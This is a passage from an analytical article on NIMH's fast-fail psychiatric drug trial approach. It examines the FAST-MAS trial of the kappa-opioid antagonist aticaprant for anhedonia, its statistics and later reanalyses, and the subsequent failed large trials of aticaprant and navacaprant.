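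Suppose a psychiatrist today noticed that a cheap salt calmed people with mania, and asked NIMH to fund an early trial. She would have to name a target. NIMH's definition is broad enough that she could probably find a candidate, but with so little known about the drug, she might easily pick the wrong one. If she did, the first phase would show no engagement, and the funding would end before she had enough patients to test whether the salt relieved mania. A drug that works by an unknown route belongs in the lower left cell of the table, but under these rules nobody would collect the clinical data needed to put it there. A company would also have little reason to fund the trial, because it could not expect to profit from a common salt.

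Gordon did allow for this possibility. In 2018 he asked researchers who could not define a target to tell him, because NIMH might be preventing worthwhile trials, and Psychiatric News reported him as saying that nobody had yet done so. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone with a promising treatment and no target would more likely apply elsewhere or drop the idea than raise it with the institute's director.

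The argument from efficiency is much stronger for compounds that nobody has yet seen help a patient than for a treatment that already has a large and repeated effect, as lithium did. Without a target, researchers have little reason to choose one unproven compound over another, and a failed trial doesn't help them decide what to try next. For a treatment like lithium, the most valuable thing to learn is whether the effect is real, and a well-run ordinary trial can establish that. In such cases, a funder could require researchers to measure plausible targets without making the next phase of funding depend on the result. NIMH already does something close to this in its effectiveness trials.

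## What did the kappa-opioid trial do and find?

The fast-fail trial of aticaprant, known as FAST-MAS, was the first full use of NIMH's method. It tested whether the drug, by blocking kappa-opioid receptors, would strengthen the brain's response to an expected reward in people with anhedonia. The psychiatrist Andrew Krystal led the trial under an NIMH contract, and his team published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. Aticaprant had the predicted effect on the brain, but the evidence that it relieved anhedonia was much weaker.

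### Why the kappa-opioid receptor?

NIMH wrote the contract to steer investigators away from familiar drugs, so it excluded compounds that acted on the same molecular targets as psychiatric drugs already on the market. It wanted compounds that might treat features, such as anhedonia, that occur across several mood and anxiety disorders.

The kappa-opioid receptor was a good candidate because it connects stress to reward. *Selective kappa-opioid antagonism ameliorates anhedonic behavior* (Pizzagalli, Smoski and colleagues, 2020) describes how stress makes the brain release dynorphin, a natural opioid that activates kappa receptors. The activated receptors then reduce dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the ventral striatum most closely tied to reward. In rodents, drugs that activate the receptor cut dopamine release there by half, while a blocker delivered directly to the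 region raised it by 175%.

The animals' behaviour was consistent with this account. Rodents given a kappa activator needed stronger electrical stimulation of the brain's reward pathways before they would work for it, which researchers treat as a sign of anhedonia. Blockers had the opposite effect. They also made rodents struggle longer in the forced swim test, which has a similar weakness to the tail suspension test.

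Krystal's team used fMRI activity in the ventral striatum as its main measure because earlier studies combining PET with fMRI had found that people who released more dopamine when expecting a reward also showed more activity there. The team hypothesized that aticaprant would block the receptor, dopamine release would rise, the ventral striatum would respond more strongly to expected rewards, and anhedonia would ease. They did not measure dopamine in the trial's participants, so the rise in dopamine release remained an inference from other studies.

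The drug also had to avoid blocking other opioid receptors. *Determining Pharmacological Selectivity of the Kappa Opioid Receptor Antagonist LY2456302 Using Pupillometry* reports that naltrexone, which blocks several kinds, has shown no benefit for mood and makes some patients feel worse. The study used changes in pupil size in rats and humans to test how selective aticaprant was (LY2456302 is one of its earlier names).

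The evidence that aticaprant reaches its receptor was unusually good. In an earlier PET study, a single 10 mg dose occupied about 97% of kappa receptors after two and a half hours, and occupancy stayed above 60% until the next dose was due. Krystal's team chose 10 mg partly because of this result and partly because it was the highest dose that existing toxicity studies supported for eight weeks of daily use. They did not repeat the PET scans in their own participants. Because they used only one dose level, they also could not test whether the brain response rose with the dose, a test NIMH now expects of early drug trials.

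### Who took part, and what they did

Between August 2015 and August 2017, the investigators enrolled people aged 21 to 65 at six US centres. Participants needed a diagnosis of depression, bipolar disorder, PTSD or one of several anxiety disorders, and a score of at least 20 on the Snaith-Hamilton Pleasure Scale (SHAPS). On this 14-item questionnaire, people report whether they would enjoy things like a favourite television programme. Scores run from 14 to 56, and higher scores mean worse anhedonia. Participants could not take antidepressants or other drugs that act strongly on the brain during the trial.

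The investigators had hoped that a third of participants would have an anxiety disorder without current depression, but they lowered the target to 20% because these people were hard to recruit. They had also planned to select people whose ventral striatum responded weakly to rewards, but dropped the plan because too little was known about the statistical properties of the fMRI measure. The trial therefore selected people by how much pleasure they reported feeling, without checking that they had the brain deficit the drug was supposed to correct.

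The investigators screened 163 people and enrolled 89. They randomly assigned 45 to aticaprant and 44 to placebo for eight weeks, and planned to scan all 89 before and after treatment.

In the scanner, participants played a game called the Monetary Incentive Delay task. In one round:

1. A shape appears for half a second. It tells the player that this round offers a chance to win money, a risk of losing money, or neither.
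2. The player waits for between 2.25 and 3.75 seconds.
3. A red square flashes for 0.15 seconds, and the player presses a button as fast as possible. A fast enough press wins the money or avoids the loss.
4. A few seconds later, the screen shows the result, such as a win of $5.

Each scan included 120 rounds, 40 of each kind. The investigators used a practice session to set the required speed so that players would succeed about 70% of the time. The primary outcome came from the first two steps, before the player had won anything. The investigators compared activity in the ventral striatum while players expected a possible win with activity when no money was at stake. Each person's score was the average *z*-statistic across the region, which expresses this difference relative to the noise in the scan. A score of zero would mean no extra response to the chance of winning.

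There were two secondary outcomes. One was the SHAPS score. The other came from the Probabilistic Reward Task, in which a cartoon face briefly shows one of two mouths, 11.5 mm or 13 mm long, and the participant has to say whether it was short or long. The difference is hard to see in a tenth of a second. Unknown to participants, correct answers for one mouth (the "rich" one) earn 20 cents three times as often as correct answers for the other (the "lean" one). Most people drift towards the better-paid answer when they are unsure, and people with anhedonia tend to drift less. Researchers calculate this response bias as

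$$\log b = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{rich}_{\text{correct}} \times \text{lean}_{\text{incorrect}}}{\text{rich}_{\text{incorrect}} \times \text{lean}_{\text{correct}}}$$

after adding 0.5 to each count to avoid zeros. A positive value means that the person favours the rich answer.

The decision to proceed to larger trials depended only on whether the scan showed that aticaprant raised ventral striatum activity. Without that increase, the investigators would not have supported going further, even if every symptom measure had improved.

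### The main results

The investigators adjusted the results in the table for each person's starting score, age, sex and site. The published *p*-values are one-sided. The last column doubles them, except for the planned reward-task result, where it gives the two-sided value the investigators reported in their text.

| Outcome after 8 weeks | Aticaprant | Placebo | Effect size (g) | Published *p* | Two-sided *p* |
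|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral striatum, expecting a gain (primary) | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.0095 | 0.019 |
| SHAPS (secondary; lower is better) | 30.8 | 32.4 | 0.44 | 0.0345 | 0.069 |
| Reward task, growth in bias between blocks (secondary) | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.10 | >0.10 | 0.48 |
| Reward task, overall bias (exploratory) | 0.153 | 0.070 | 0.49 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Ventral striatum, expecting a loss (exploratory) | 0.73 | 0.07 | 1.12 | <0.001 | <0.002 |
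| Enjoyment of present pleasures (exploratory) | 29.3 | 27.1 | 0.51 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| Hamilton depression scale (exploratory; lower is better) | 10.8 | 11.1 | 0.09 | >0.10 | >0.20 |

The primary outcome met its goal. The estimated effect was moderate but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.99. The result held when the team filled in missing scans statistically and when they analysed only people who completed the trial. At each of the six sites, average activity at the end was higher in the aticaprant group than in the placebo group, although some groups contained only one or two people.

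Participants did the Probabilistic Reward Task in two blocks of 100 trials, and the investigators predicted that aticaprant would increase the growth in bias from the first block to the second. In their planned analysis, they tested for this as a three-way interaction between treatment, block and time, and found no sign of it. A simpler comparison, which averaged the two blocks, did favour the drug.

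Krystal's team gave a reasonable explanation for this. They had shortened the task from the usual three blocks to two to save participants' time, and data they analysed later showed that bias grows less over two blocks. Previous studies of depression had also tended to find a difference in overall bias rather than in its growth. But the team reached this explanation after the planned test had failed, so the result for overall bias is tentative until another study tests it.

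Only two of the eleven exploratory outcomes measured outside the MRI scanner significantly favoured aticaprant: overall bias on the reward task and a questionnaire subscale on enjoying pleasures as they happen. The groups did not differ on depression, anxiety, overall severity of illness, cognitive and physical functioning, or willingness to work for larger rewards. When people marked how much pleasure they felt on a line, the placebo group finished slightly higher (4.6 against 4.2), but the aticaprant group had started lower and gained slightly more.

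Aticaprant caused no serious adverse events. Five people on the drug had itching that was more than mild, compared with one on placebo, and three had rashes that were more than mild, compared with none on placebo. The investigators did not ask participants which treatment they thought they were taking, so they could not tell whether such side effects had revealed it. A correct guess would be more likely to distort a questionnaire than a brain scan, but it could perhaps also make someone keener on a game played for money.

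### How much do the one-sided tests matter?

A one-sided test counts only differences in the predicted direction as evidence, which halves the *p*-value when the result goes that way. The investigators chose one-sided tests in advance. This choice is defensible for the primary outcome, because they only had to decide whether the drug raised activity enough to continue, and the result is also significant in a two-sided test.

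The choice matters much more for symptoms. With two-sided tests, neither the SHAPS result nor the simpler result from the reward task reaches the usual threshold of 0.05. The investigators also did not correct for testing several outcomes. Some of the published confidence intervals are also hard to explain. The interval for overall bias on the reward task runs from 0.45 to 0.54, but a standard calculation for 76 people gives about 0.03 to 0.95. The interval for the enjoyment subscale includes zero even though the investigators call the difference significant. The interval for the primary outcome is about as wide as it should be.

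The SHAPS effect also looks larger in standardised units than in points. The groups differed by 1.6 points on a scale with a 42-point range. The investigators got an effect size of 0.44 by dividing that difference by the spread left after their statistical adjustment, which was about 3.7 points. Dividing instead by the spread of scores at the start, 7.4 points, gives about 0.22. The same change lowers the primary effect only from 0.58 to about 0.5. The investigators called the size of the SHAPS effect "of uncertain clinical importance" because there was no accepted standard for judging it.

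The SHAPS result also depended on adjusting for starting scores. By chance, the aticaprant group began with worse anhedonia (36.4 points against 33.4). When the investigators reran the analysis without the adjustment, the SHAPS difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31). They reported that the brain result remained significant without it (*p* < 0.027), but the *F* value they gave, 1.9, would normally give a one-sided *p* of about 0.09, so one of those figures is probably a mistake. Adjusting for baseline is standard, and the European Medicines Agency recommends it, but the SHAPS result would be more convincing if it were significant without the adjustment.

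The benefit on the SHAPS also varied by site, which is another reason to treat the average cautiously. At one centre the aticaprant group finished 5.3 points better than the placebo group, and at another it finished 2.8 points worse. The investigators had not planned to compare sites, and the groups were small, so the variation could easily be noise.

### Why did activity fall in the placebo group?

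The two groups began with nearly identical activity in the ventral striatum, 0.63 for aticaprant and 0.64 for placebo. After eight weeks, the adjusted averages were 0.72 for aticaprant and 0.33 for placebo. On these figures, roughly three-quarters of the gap came from a fall in the placebo group. In a follow-up analysis of each group separately, the investigators found an effect size of 0.30 for the rise with aticaprant and 0.52 for the fall with placebo.

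Krystal's team attributed the fall to habituation, since the game is less exciting the second time. In an earlier study, activity dropped in 26 of 29 people with anhedonia when they repeated the task in the same session. In another, healthy people showed a small but not statistically significant drop between sessions about 48 days apart. The team had expected something like this, so they planned to compare the drug with placebo rather than with each person's first scan. In their view, aticaprant raised activity even though it tends to fall when people repeat the task.

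The comparison with placebo is the right one despite habituation, because both groups repeated the task. But habituation does make the result harder to interpret. Aticaprant may have strengthened a weak response to reward, or it may have slowed the decline that comes with familiarity. Slowing that decline might do little for someone who no longer enjoys food or company. The evidence for a large decline over eight weeks is also thin, since the study with a similar gap between scans did not find a significant one. If the placebo group's fall was partly chance, the trial's estimate of the drug's effect is too high. Adding a group of patients who had two scans and no pills would not have settled whether it was chance, but a second trial with the same task could show whether the fall recurs.

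However, the largest effect appeared when participants expected to lose money. Average activity in that condition was 0.73 with aticaprant and 0.07 with placebo. Earlier studies had also found that the ventral striatum responds to possible losses, and the investigators suggested that activity there reflects how much an upcoming event matters to a person, whether it is good or bad. Anhedonia might then be a general loss of motivation. This is plausible, but it differs from the idea that led them to choose expected gains as the primary outcome. The result could also mean that the drug simply made people more engaged with the game.

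### Did the people whose brains changed feel better?

The investigators found only a weak correlation (0.2) between the change in ventral striatum activity and the change in SHAPS score, so differences in one accounted for about 4% of the differences in the other. They reported the correlation as significant, but they had not planned the analysis, and a two-sided test would probably give a *p* between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on how many people it included. *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* mentions this association. Even a strong correlation would not have shown that the change in brain activity produced the benefit.

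Krystal's team also reported that people with low activity at the start tended to show the largest increases, and suggested using a first scan to choose patients likely to respond to the drug. However, the correlation was nearly as strong in the placebo group (−0.50) as in the aticaprant group (−0.60). Unusually low measurements tend to be followed by higher ones whatever the treatment, which could account for most of this pattern. The team also defined response as a larger change on the scan, whether or not the person felt better.

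In *Using latent profile analyses to classify subjects with anhedonia*, Darrow, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2023) looked for subgroups among the same 89 people. They found two, which differed mainly in how severe people said their anhedonia was. The less severe group tended to respond to aticaprant on the scan, the reward task and ratings of functioning, while the more severe group tended to respond on questionnaires about pleasure. These were only trends in small groups. If the trends are real, the people whose brain measure changed most were not the ones who reported the most relief.

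### What later analyses of the same participants added

The most encouraging follow-up was a trial-by-trial reanalysis of the reward task by Pizzagalli's team, using the 55 people who had usable data from both sessions. The difference in starting SHAPS scores was larger in this smaller set (37.3 against 33.0), so the team adjusted for it. Overall response bias was again higher after aticaprant, this time with a two-sided *p* of 0.035, but the planned three-way interaction was again absent.

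They then fitted a model that separates two ways people with anhedonia might differ. A person's learning rate is how readily their choices change after a reward, and their reward sensitivity is how strongly they respond to the reward itself. People who took aticaprant had a higher learning rate than people on placebo but the same reward sensitivity. Pizzagalli and colleagues had predicted this because other studies had found that drugs acting on dopamine alter learning rate.

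The placebo group declined here too. Its probability of choosing the rich answer when that answer was correct fell, while the aticaprant group's rose. Bias increased in 16 of the 24 people on the drug and 13 of the 31 on placebo. An ordinary test on those counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.07, although the published value is below 0.005. These results come from a subset of the original participants, so they make the first result more precise but don't independently confirm it.

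These findings are also hard to fit together. The scan measured the expectation of reward, but participants reported no improvement on the questionnaire subscale about looking forward to pleasures (32.8 against 32.6). They did report enjoying pleasures more in the moment, but the model showed no change in reward sensitivity, which is supposed to measure roughly that. Different measures of anhedonia often give different results, and the trial was too small to detect modest effects on all of them. Still, the investigators' claim that the drug had a "coherent effect" across brain, behaviour and self-report seems too strong.

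A second reanalysis, *Selective KOR antagonist alters functional patch sizes in individualized brain system* (Fung, Potash and colleagues, 2025), used scans from the 64 people who had completed both. Brain networks do not occupy exactly the same places in everyone, so the researchers mapped them separately for each person. They began with a standard map of 17 networks, then repeatedly reassigned each point on the brain's surface to the network whose activity it followed most closely. Once the map stopped changing, they measured the size of each patch.

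After aticaprant, one patch in the right prefrontal cortex had shrunk, and the parts of the right pallidum, amygdala and thalamus linked to a network involved in reward and emotion had grown. Fung and colleagues suggested that this might be a return towards normal, but the trial had no healthy participants for comparison. They found changes only in regions they had selected beforehand, and none in the nucleus accumbens, where the original hypothesis located the drug's effect. Patch size and activity are different measurements, so the lack of change there neither contradicts nor supports the primary result.

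None of the changes was clearly related to symptoms. Among these 64 people, average SHAPS scores fell from 35.9 to 31.8 with aticaprant and from 33.6 to 31.4 with placebo.

### What the investigators and NIMH concluded

Krystal's team concluded that the trial "robustly establishes" proof of mechanism for blocking the kappa receptor and justified larger trials with clinical outcomes. That fairly describes how the drug performed against the rule they had set, but "robustly" is a strong word for a single trial of 89 people in which most of the difference came from a fall in the placebo group. They also thought aticaprant probably acted on anhedonia specifically, since it had little effect on depression scores. They acknowledged that the trial could not test this properly, because participants did not need to be depressed and many had fairly mild symptoms.

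The researchers also saw support for the fast-fail method. The effect on the scan (0.58) was larger than the effects on behaviour (0.49) and on the SHAPS (0.44), as expected if biomarkers allow smaller trials. But with so few participants, chance could easily produce differences of this size.

NIMH's announcement, *Fast-Fail Trial Shows New Approach to Identifying Brain Targets for Clinical Treatments*, described the receptor as a possible target for treating anhedonia. It gave the number of participants as 86, which matches the number who received their assigned treatment. Mi Hillefors, a senior official in NIMH's translational research division, called the trial "the first successful implementation of the fast-fail approach", meaning that the method was workable and had produced a clear answer about the brain. Krystal's team acknowledged that nobody could yet point to an effective treatment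 that had come from the approach, and that larger trials would have to show whether it was useful.

They also argued in advance that if a large trial of aticaprant found no benefit, it would show that the hypothesised effect on the brain does not lead to the expected clinical effect. That conclusion holds only if the drug has the same effect on the brain in the larger trial's patients. Participants in FAST-MAS could not take antidepressants, whereas *Efficacy and safety of aticaprant, a kappa receptor antagonist* reports a later Phase II trial of the drug in people with major depression who were already taking an antidepressant.

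## Did the kappa-opioid result hold up in large trials?

Aticaprant did no better than placebo in two large trials completed by Johnson & Johnson, and a second drug that blocks the same receptor failed in three more. A smaller industry trial had looked promising a few years earlier. The published results of the large trials include no brain scans, which makes it harder to say why aticaprant failed.

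### A promising Phase II trial

Johnson & Johnson began its own Phase II trial of aticaprant in July 2018, well before Krystal's team published the FAST-MAS results. The trial's results appeared in *Neuropsychopharmacology* in 2024 as *Efficacy and safety of aticaprant, a kappa receptor antagonist*. Unlike the patients in FAST-MAS, all of the patients in this trial had major depression and had improved too little on an SSRI or SNRI, both common types of antidepressant, which they kept taking during the trial. The primary outcome was the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), on which a clinician scores ten symptoms for a total between 0 and 60, with higher scores meaning worse depression. The company's researchers collected blood and saliva for exploratory analyses but reported no brain imaging.

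Everyone first took placebo for about three weeks, without knowing when or whether they would switch to the drug. The researchers then randomly assigned 169 people to take 10 mg of aticaprant a day or continue on placebo for six weeks. The main analysis left out people whose scores had already fallen by at least 30% in the first three weeks, because people who improve readily on placebo can hide a drug's effect. In the table, negative numbers favour aticaprant, and effect sizes are in brackets.

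| Difference from placebo after 6 weeks | Main analysis (121 people) | Everyone (166 people) |
|---|---|---|
| MADRS | −2.1 (0.23) | −3.1 (0.36) |
| MADRS, people with more severe anhedonia | −3.2 (0.36) | −5.1 (0.56) |
| MADRS, people with less severe anhedonia | −0.6 (0.07) | −1.9 (0.24) |
| SHAPS | −0.7 (0.07) | −0.8 (0.08) |

The company called the main result significant, but its threshold was very lenient, a one-sided *p* of 0.20, which a drug with no effect would pass one time in five. The researchers chose it so that a fairly small trial would be unlikely to miss a useful drug, which is reasonable when deciding whether to run a bigger trial. The main result had a one-sided *p* of 0.044, or about 0.09 two-sided, and the effect was half the 0.45 they had assumed in planning the trial. The result for all 166 people was much stronger, with a two-sided *p* of about 0.003. The researchers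 had expected the drug to look better once they removed the early improvers, but it looked worse. Removing them had not lowered the placebo response, which was 45.8% in the remaining group and 44.4% overall.

The pattern of symptoms was also the reverse of that in FAST-MAS, where aticaprant had an effect size of 0.44 on anhedonia and 0.09 on depression. In the company's trial, it had some effect on depression and almost none on anhedonia, measured with the same questionnaire, the SHAPS. The researchers suggested that the longer treatment in FAST-MAS, differences in how ill people were, or the antidepressants might explain this. In an unplanned analysis, they also found that aticaprant improved a group of five MADRS items associated with anhedonia in the more anhedonic patients. But those items include sadness and poor concentration, so this is weak evidence of a specific effect on pleasure.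 *Depression in neurodegenerative disease*, a later review, says that aticaprant reduced anhedonia in the trial, which the SHAPS result does not support.

People with severe anhedonia benefited more, which fitted the theory, and the company then made such people the main group in its Phase III trials. The evidence for that choice was weak. A calculation from the published intervals for all 166 people gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.15 for the difference in benefit between the more and less anhedonic groups.

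### Five large trials of two drugs

Johnson & Johnson tested aticaprant in a Phase III programme called VENTURA. The two completed trials had almost the same design. Participants took 10 mg of aticaprant or placebo for six weeks, along with an SSRI or SNRI that had not worked well enough. The main analysis covered adults under 65 with moderate-to-severe anhedonia, though both trials also enrolled some older people and some without much anhedonia.

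The EU Clinical Trials Register's *Randomized, Double-blind, Multicenter, Parallel-group, Placebo-controlled Study to Evaluate the Efficacy* (2025) reports the results of VENTURA-1, which treated 511 people in 13 countries and had 313 of them in the main comparison. Aticaprant lowered the MADRS score by 0.9 points more than placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.24 points better to 1.49 points worse (*p* = 0.467). VENTURA-2 treated 440 people and also had 313 in the main comparison. The EU Clinical Trials Register's *A Randomized, Double-blind, Multicenter, Parallel-group, Placebo-controlled Study to Evaluate the Efficacy* (2025) reports a difference of 0.5 points in aticaprant's favor, with an interval from 2.95 better to 1.90 worse (*p* = 0.67).

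Both trials measured anhedonia with the Dimensional Anhedonia Rating Scale (DARS), a 17-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, where higher scores mean less anhedonia. In VENTURA-1, scores rose by 12.0 points with aticaprant and 10.5 with placebo. In VENTURA-2, they rose by 8.8 with aticaprant and 8.2 with placebo. The register gives no significance test for these results, but a rough calculation puts both differences below one standard error, so chance could easily explain them.

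VENTURA-1 alone might have left some room for optimism. More people on aticaprant than on placebo had their MADRS score fall by at least half (29.4% against 22.8%), and more reported little or no loss of interest at the end (52.3% against 41.2%). VENTURA-2 did not repeat either result, with corresponding figures of 27.9% against 28.3% and 46.3% against 50.8%.

In March 2025, Johnson & Johnson (2025) ended the programme because of "insufficient efficacy in the target patient population". The programme had spanned five studies, according to pharmaphorum's *One of J&J's blockbuster depression hopes has flamed out*, and the company had hoped for peak sales of $1 billion to $5 billion a year.

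Navacaprant blocks the same receptor but did not go through NIMH's programme. Neumora tested it in three Phase III trials with the same design, called KOASTAL. Patients took 80 mg a day or placebo for six weeks, without another antidepressant. Neumora (2025) reported in January that KOASTAL-1 had found no difference between the drug and placebo on the MADRS. The company then cited aticaprant's Phase II data as evidence that the mechanism worked and that its own failure might be an anomaly, according to Fierce Biotech's *J&J fails to ace Ventura, stopping phase 3 depression program*. VENTURA's failure two months later weakened that argument. In June 2026, Neumora (2026) announced that KOASTAL-2 and KOASTAL-3 had also failed, and dropped the drug.

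| Trial | Patients | MADRS change, drug | MADRS change, placebo | Difference | *p* | Anhedonia, drug against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VENTURA-1 (aticaprant) | 313 | −12.3 | −11.4 | −0.9 | 0.467 | DARS: +12.0 against +10.5 |
| VENTURA-2 (aticaprant) | 313 | −10.0 | −9.4 | −0.5 | 0.67 | DARS: +8.8 against +8.2 |
| KOASTAL-1 (navacaprant) | 383 | −12.5 | −12.5 | 0.0 | 0.993 | SHAPS: −5.8 against −5.5 |
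| KOASTAL-2 (navacaprant) | 430 | −12.2 | −12.0 | −0.3 | 0.813 | SHAPS: not significant |
| KOASTAL-3 (navacaprant) | 422 | −10.1 | −10.8 | 0.7 | 0.480 | SHAPS: not significant |

Combining the two VENTURA trials gives a benefit of about 0.7 points (an effect size of about 0.07), with an interval from 2.4 points better to 1.0 worse. That interval excludes the 3.1-point benefit in the full Phase II sample, and the 3.2- and 5.1-point benefits in patients with severe anhedonia, whom VENTURA was meant to help. The benefit of about 2 points in the main Phase II analysis falls just inside it. Across the three KOASTAL trials, the average difference, weighted by number of patients, slightly favours placebo.

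In KOASTAL-1, women improved by 2.7 points more on navacaprant than on placebo, while men improved by 3.2 points less. The women also had a significant benefit on the SHAPS (*p* = 0.015). The drug could help women and harm men by about the same amount, but chance variation around an average effect of zero is a simpler explanation. Neumora's announcement of the two later trials gives no results by sex, so it does not show whether the pattern recurred.

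### Is the kappa receptor the wrong target?

The simplest explanation is that blocking kappa-opioid receptors does little for depression. Two drugs failed in trials with more than 1,800 patients in their main analyses, some taking antidepressants and some not. Aticaprant probably did reach its receptor, since VENTURA used the same 10 mg dose that had occupied nearly all kappa receptors in the earlier PET study. As in FAST-MAS, itching was also much more common on aticaprant than on placebo (12.3% against 2.3% in VENTURA-1, and 11.5% against 4.0% in VENTURA-2). Patients were therefore evidently taking the drug, although itching doesn't show what happened in the brain's reward system.

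An older drug combination, buprenorphine and samidorphan, also did poorly. Buprenorphine blocks kappa receptors but partly activates another opioid receptor, so developers added samidorphan to cancel that activation. *Depression in neurodegenerative disease* cites a meta-analysis of 1,242 patients that found an effect of 0.07, not significantly different from zero. The combination tests the kappa receptor less directly because it acts on two receptors.

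These failures are evidence against the claim that blocking the kappa-opioid receptor relieves depression. A further claim, from FAST-MAS, is that blocking it strengthens the brain's response to reward and that this relieves anhedonia. The reward system could matter a great deal even if kappa blockers are a poor way to influence it. The drugs work by undoing the effects of dynorphin, so they have little to undo in a patient whose dynorphin is not unusually active. None of these trials measured dynorphin in the brain. The Phase II researchers instead used scores on SHAPS, a questionnaire about pleasure, which is a very indirect measure of a brain chemical.

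A recent trial of a different drug suggests that the reward system does matter. Pramipexole, a Parkinson's drug, activates dopamine receptors directly. Ventorp, Asp and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, randomly assigned 85 people with marked anhedonia to take pramipexole or placebo for nine weeks, in addition to their usual medication. SHAPS scores fell by 4.0 points more with pramipexole than with placebo, an effect size of 0.62, and the effect size on the DARS was similar, at 0.59. The researchers also scanned 48 participants while they played a simplified version of the game from FAST-MAS. Ventral striatum activity differed between the drug and placebo groups, with an effect size of 0.64.

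That is close to the 0.58 that Krystal's team found for aticaprant, but the two drugs had very different effects on anhedonia. If ventral striatum activity were a good surrogate endpoint in Prentice's sense, two drugs that changed it equally should help patients about equally. The comparison is rough, since the trials used different scanners, tasks and patients, and nobody scanned the people in VENTURA. The pramipexole trial was also small, and two-thirds of its placebo group correctly guessed what they were taking, which can bias questionnaire answers. Still, the comparison gives a reason to doubt that a change of this size on the scan is enough to predict relief.

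There is also evidence that dopamine only partly explains anhedonia. *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment* (Penninx, Kas and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of six trials in which antidepressants that act on dopamine had a small effect on anhedonia (effect size 0.24). A related analysis of individual patients found that antidepressants acting by other routes were more effective against one symptom, the inability to feel.

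### Was the brain result real?

FAST-MAS's brain result might have been wrong, if chance rather than habituation caused much of the fall in its placebo group's activity. In the pramipexole trial, the placebo group's activity also fell, while the pramipexole group's stayed about the same. Ventorp and colleagues also attribute this to habituation. Seeing the same pattern twice makes it more likely that Krystal's team measured something real, though the second trial tested a different drug and doesn't replicate the effect of aticaprant.

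However, it does not make the result more clinically promising, because slowing habituation to a game may matter little in daily life. The weak correlation in FAST-MAS between brain change and anhedonia is consistent with this. The correlation was somewhat stronger in the pramipexole group (0.38 in the expected direction), but with only 25 people it fell just short of significance.

It's also possible that the drug has a real but small effect on the brain. Researchers are more likely to act on an early trial when chance has inflated its estimate, so the true effect tends to be smaller than the estimate. The same problem probably affected Phase II. Both trials were too small to give reliable effect sizes.

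### Patients, scales and placebo response

Antidepressants probably don't explain why kappa-opioid antagonists failed as a class. Patients in VENTURA were taking antidepressants, unlike those in FAST-MAS, and an SSRI or SNRI might blunt aticaprant's effect on the reward system or leave people with a kind of depression that is harder to treat. But KOASTAL's patients took navacaprant alone, and it failed too. Most of the patients who improved on pramipexole were also taking antidepressants, so antidepressants don't prevent every improvement in anhedonia. An interaction specific to aticaprant is still possible.

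FAST-MAS also included people with anxiety disorders and PTSD, many of them with fairly mild symptoms, and it lasted eight weeks rather than six. The large trials might have lacked the patients most likely to benefit. But nobody has identified who those patients are, and VENTURA was supposed to find them by selecting for severe anhedonia. Extra time seems unlikely to have helped much either. Penninx and colleagues recommend trials of three to twelve months for anhedonia, because people may need time to relearn what they enjoy. If aticaprant had been working slowly, its advantage over placebo should have been growing when VENTURA ended. But in VENTURA-1 the advantage was 1.2 points after two weeks, 1.7 after four and 0.9 after six, and in VENTURA-2 it was largest after two weeks.

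The trials measured anhedonia separately, so the choice of scale doesn't easily explain their results. A drug that relieved only anhedonia might barely change the MADRS total, which also covers sleep, appetite and suicidal thoughts. But navacaprant also failed on the SHAPS, which mostly measures pleasure in the moment, and aticaprant showed no clear benefit on the DARS, which also covers desire, motivation and effort. Pramipexole improved scores on both scales. A narrower measure might still detect a benefit, since Penninx and colleagues argue that anhedonia is several problems rather than one, but the benefit would matter little unless patients noticed it.

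Placebo response is harder to dismiss as an explanation. People on placebo improved by 9 to 12.5 points in the five large trials, compared with 6.6 in the full Phase II sample. Large placebo improvements can hide a modest drug effect, especially if some participants were never as ill as their first scores indicated. Neumora changed how it ran its studies in early 2025 and analysed the 426 patients who enrolled afterwards. The drug and placebo groups both improved by 12.1 points. Because the changes did not reduce the placebo response, this analysis did not really test whether that response was hiding a drug effect.

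The trials compared each drug only with placebo, with no third group taking an antidepressant known to work. If such a group had also done no better than placebo, that would have shown the trials were poor tests of any drug. Without one, readers have to rely on the confidence intervals. In VENTURA these exclude a large benefit, and most patients had plenty of room to improve, since fewer than one in five on either treatment reached remission. Placebo response could have hidden an effect of a point or two, but is unlikely to have hidden one as large as the company was hoping for.

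The evidence best supports the view that blocking kappa receptors does little for people like those in these trials, and that Phase II overestimated the benefit. It is unknown whether aticaprant also failed to change their brains.

### What does the failure say about NIMH's rule?

The fast-fail test arguably passed a drug that it should have stopped. One such failure is only weak evidence against the method, because any useful screen will pass some drugs that don't work. In the invented example earlier, the good screen passed 40% of them. Judging the ventral striatum scan as a screen would require results for many drugs, including some that failed the scan.

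Measuring symptoms didn't predict the failure either. Johnson & Johnson's Phase II trial measured symptoms in the intended patients, with nearly twice as many people as FAST-MAS, and the drug passed that trial too. A funder that looked only at depression scores would probably also have gone ahead. The failure therefore doesn't show that NIMH should return to trials that measure only symptoms.

It does suggest that the go/no-go criterion was too easy to meet. A single one-sided comparison of group averages in 89 people was enough, without a second dose or a replication. A stricter rule might have required the scan result to rise with the dose, as NIMH now expects, or to appear in two independent samples. No one can know whether aticaprant would have passed. Requiring a clear correlation between brain change and symptom relief would probably have stopped it, but could also have stopped pramipexole,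 whose brain changes did not correlate significantly with SHAPS scores either.

Another defence, which Krystal's team made in advance, is that proof of mechanism would make a later clinical failure informative. By that reasoning, aticaprant would belong in the two-by-two table with treatments that engaged their target without helping patients, and other developers could pursue other targets.

The published evidence does not quite establish whether aticaprant strengthened the ventral striatum's response to expected reward in VENTURA. The trial's register entries list depression, anhedonia, work, social functioning and side effects, but no imaging measure. Its patients had a different mix of diagnoses from those in FAST-MAS and were taking antidepressants, so their ventral striatum may not have responded in the same way. If it did, VENTURA showed that a stronger response does not relieve anhedonia,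 and researchers should be wary of the brain target itself. If it did not, VENTURA showed only that aticaprant fails to produce that response in people already on an SSRI or SNRI, and researchers should look for a better way to change it, which might be pramipexole.

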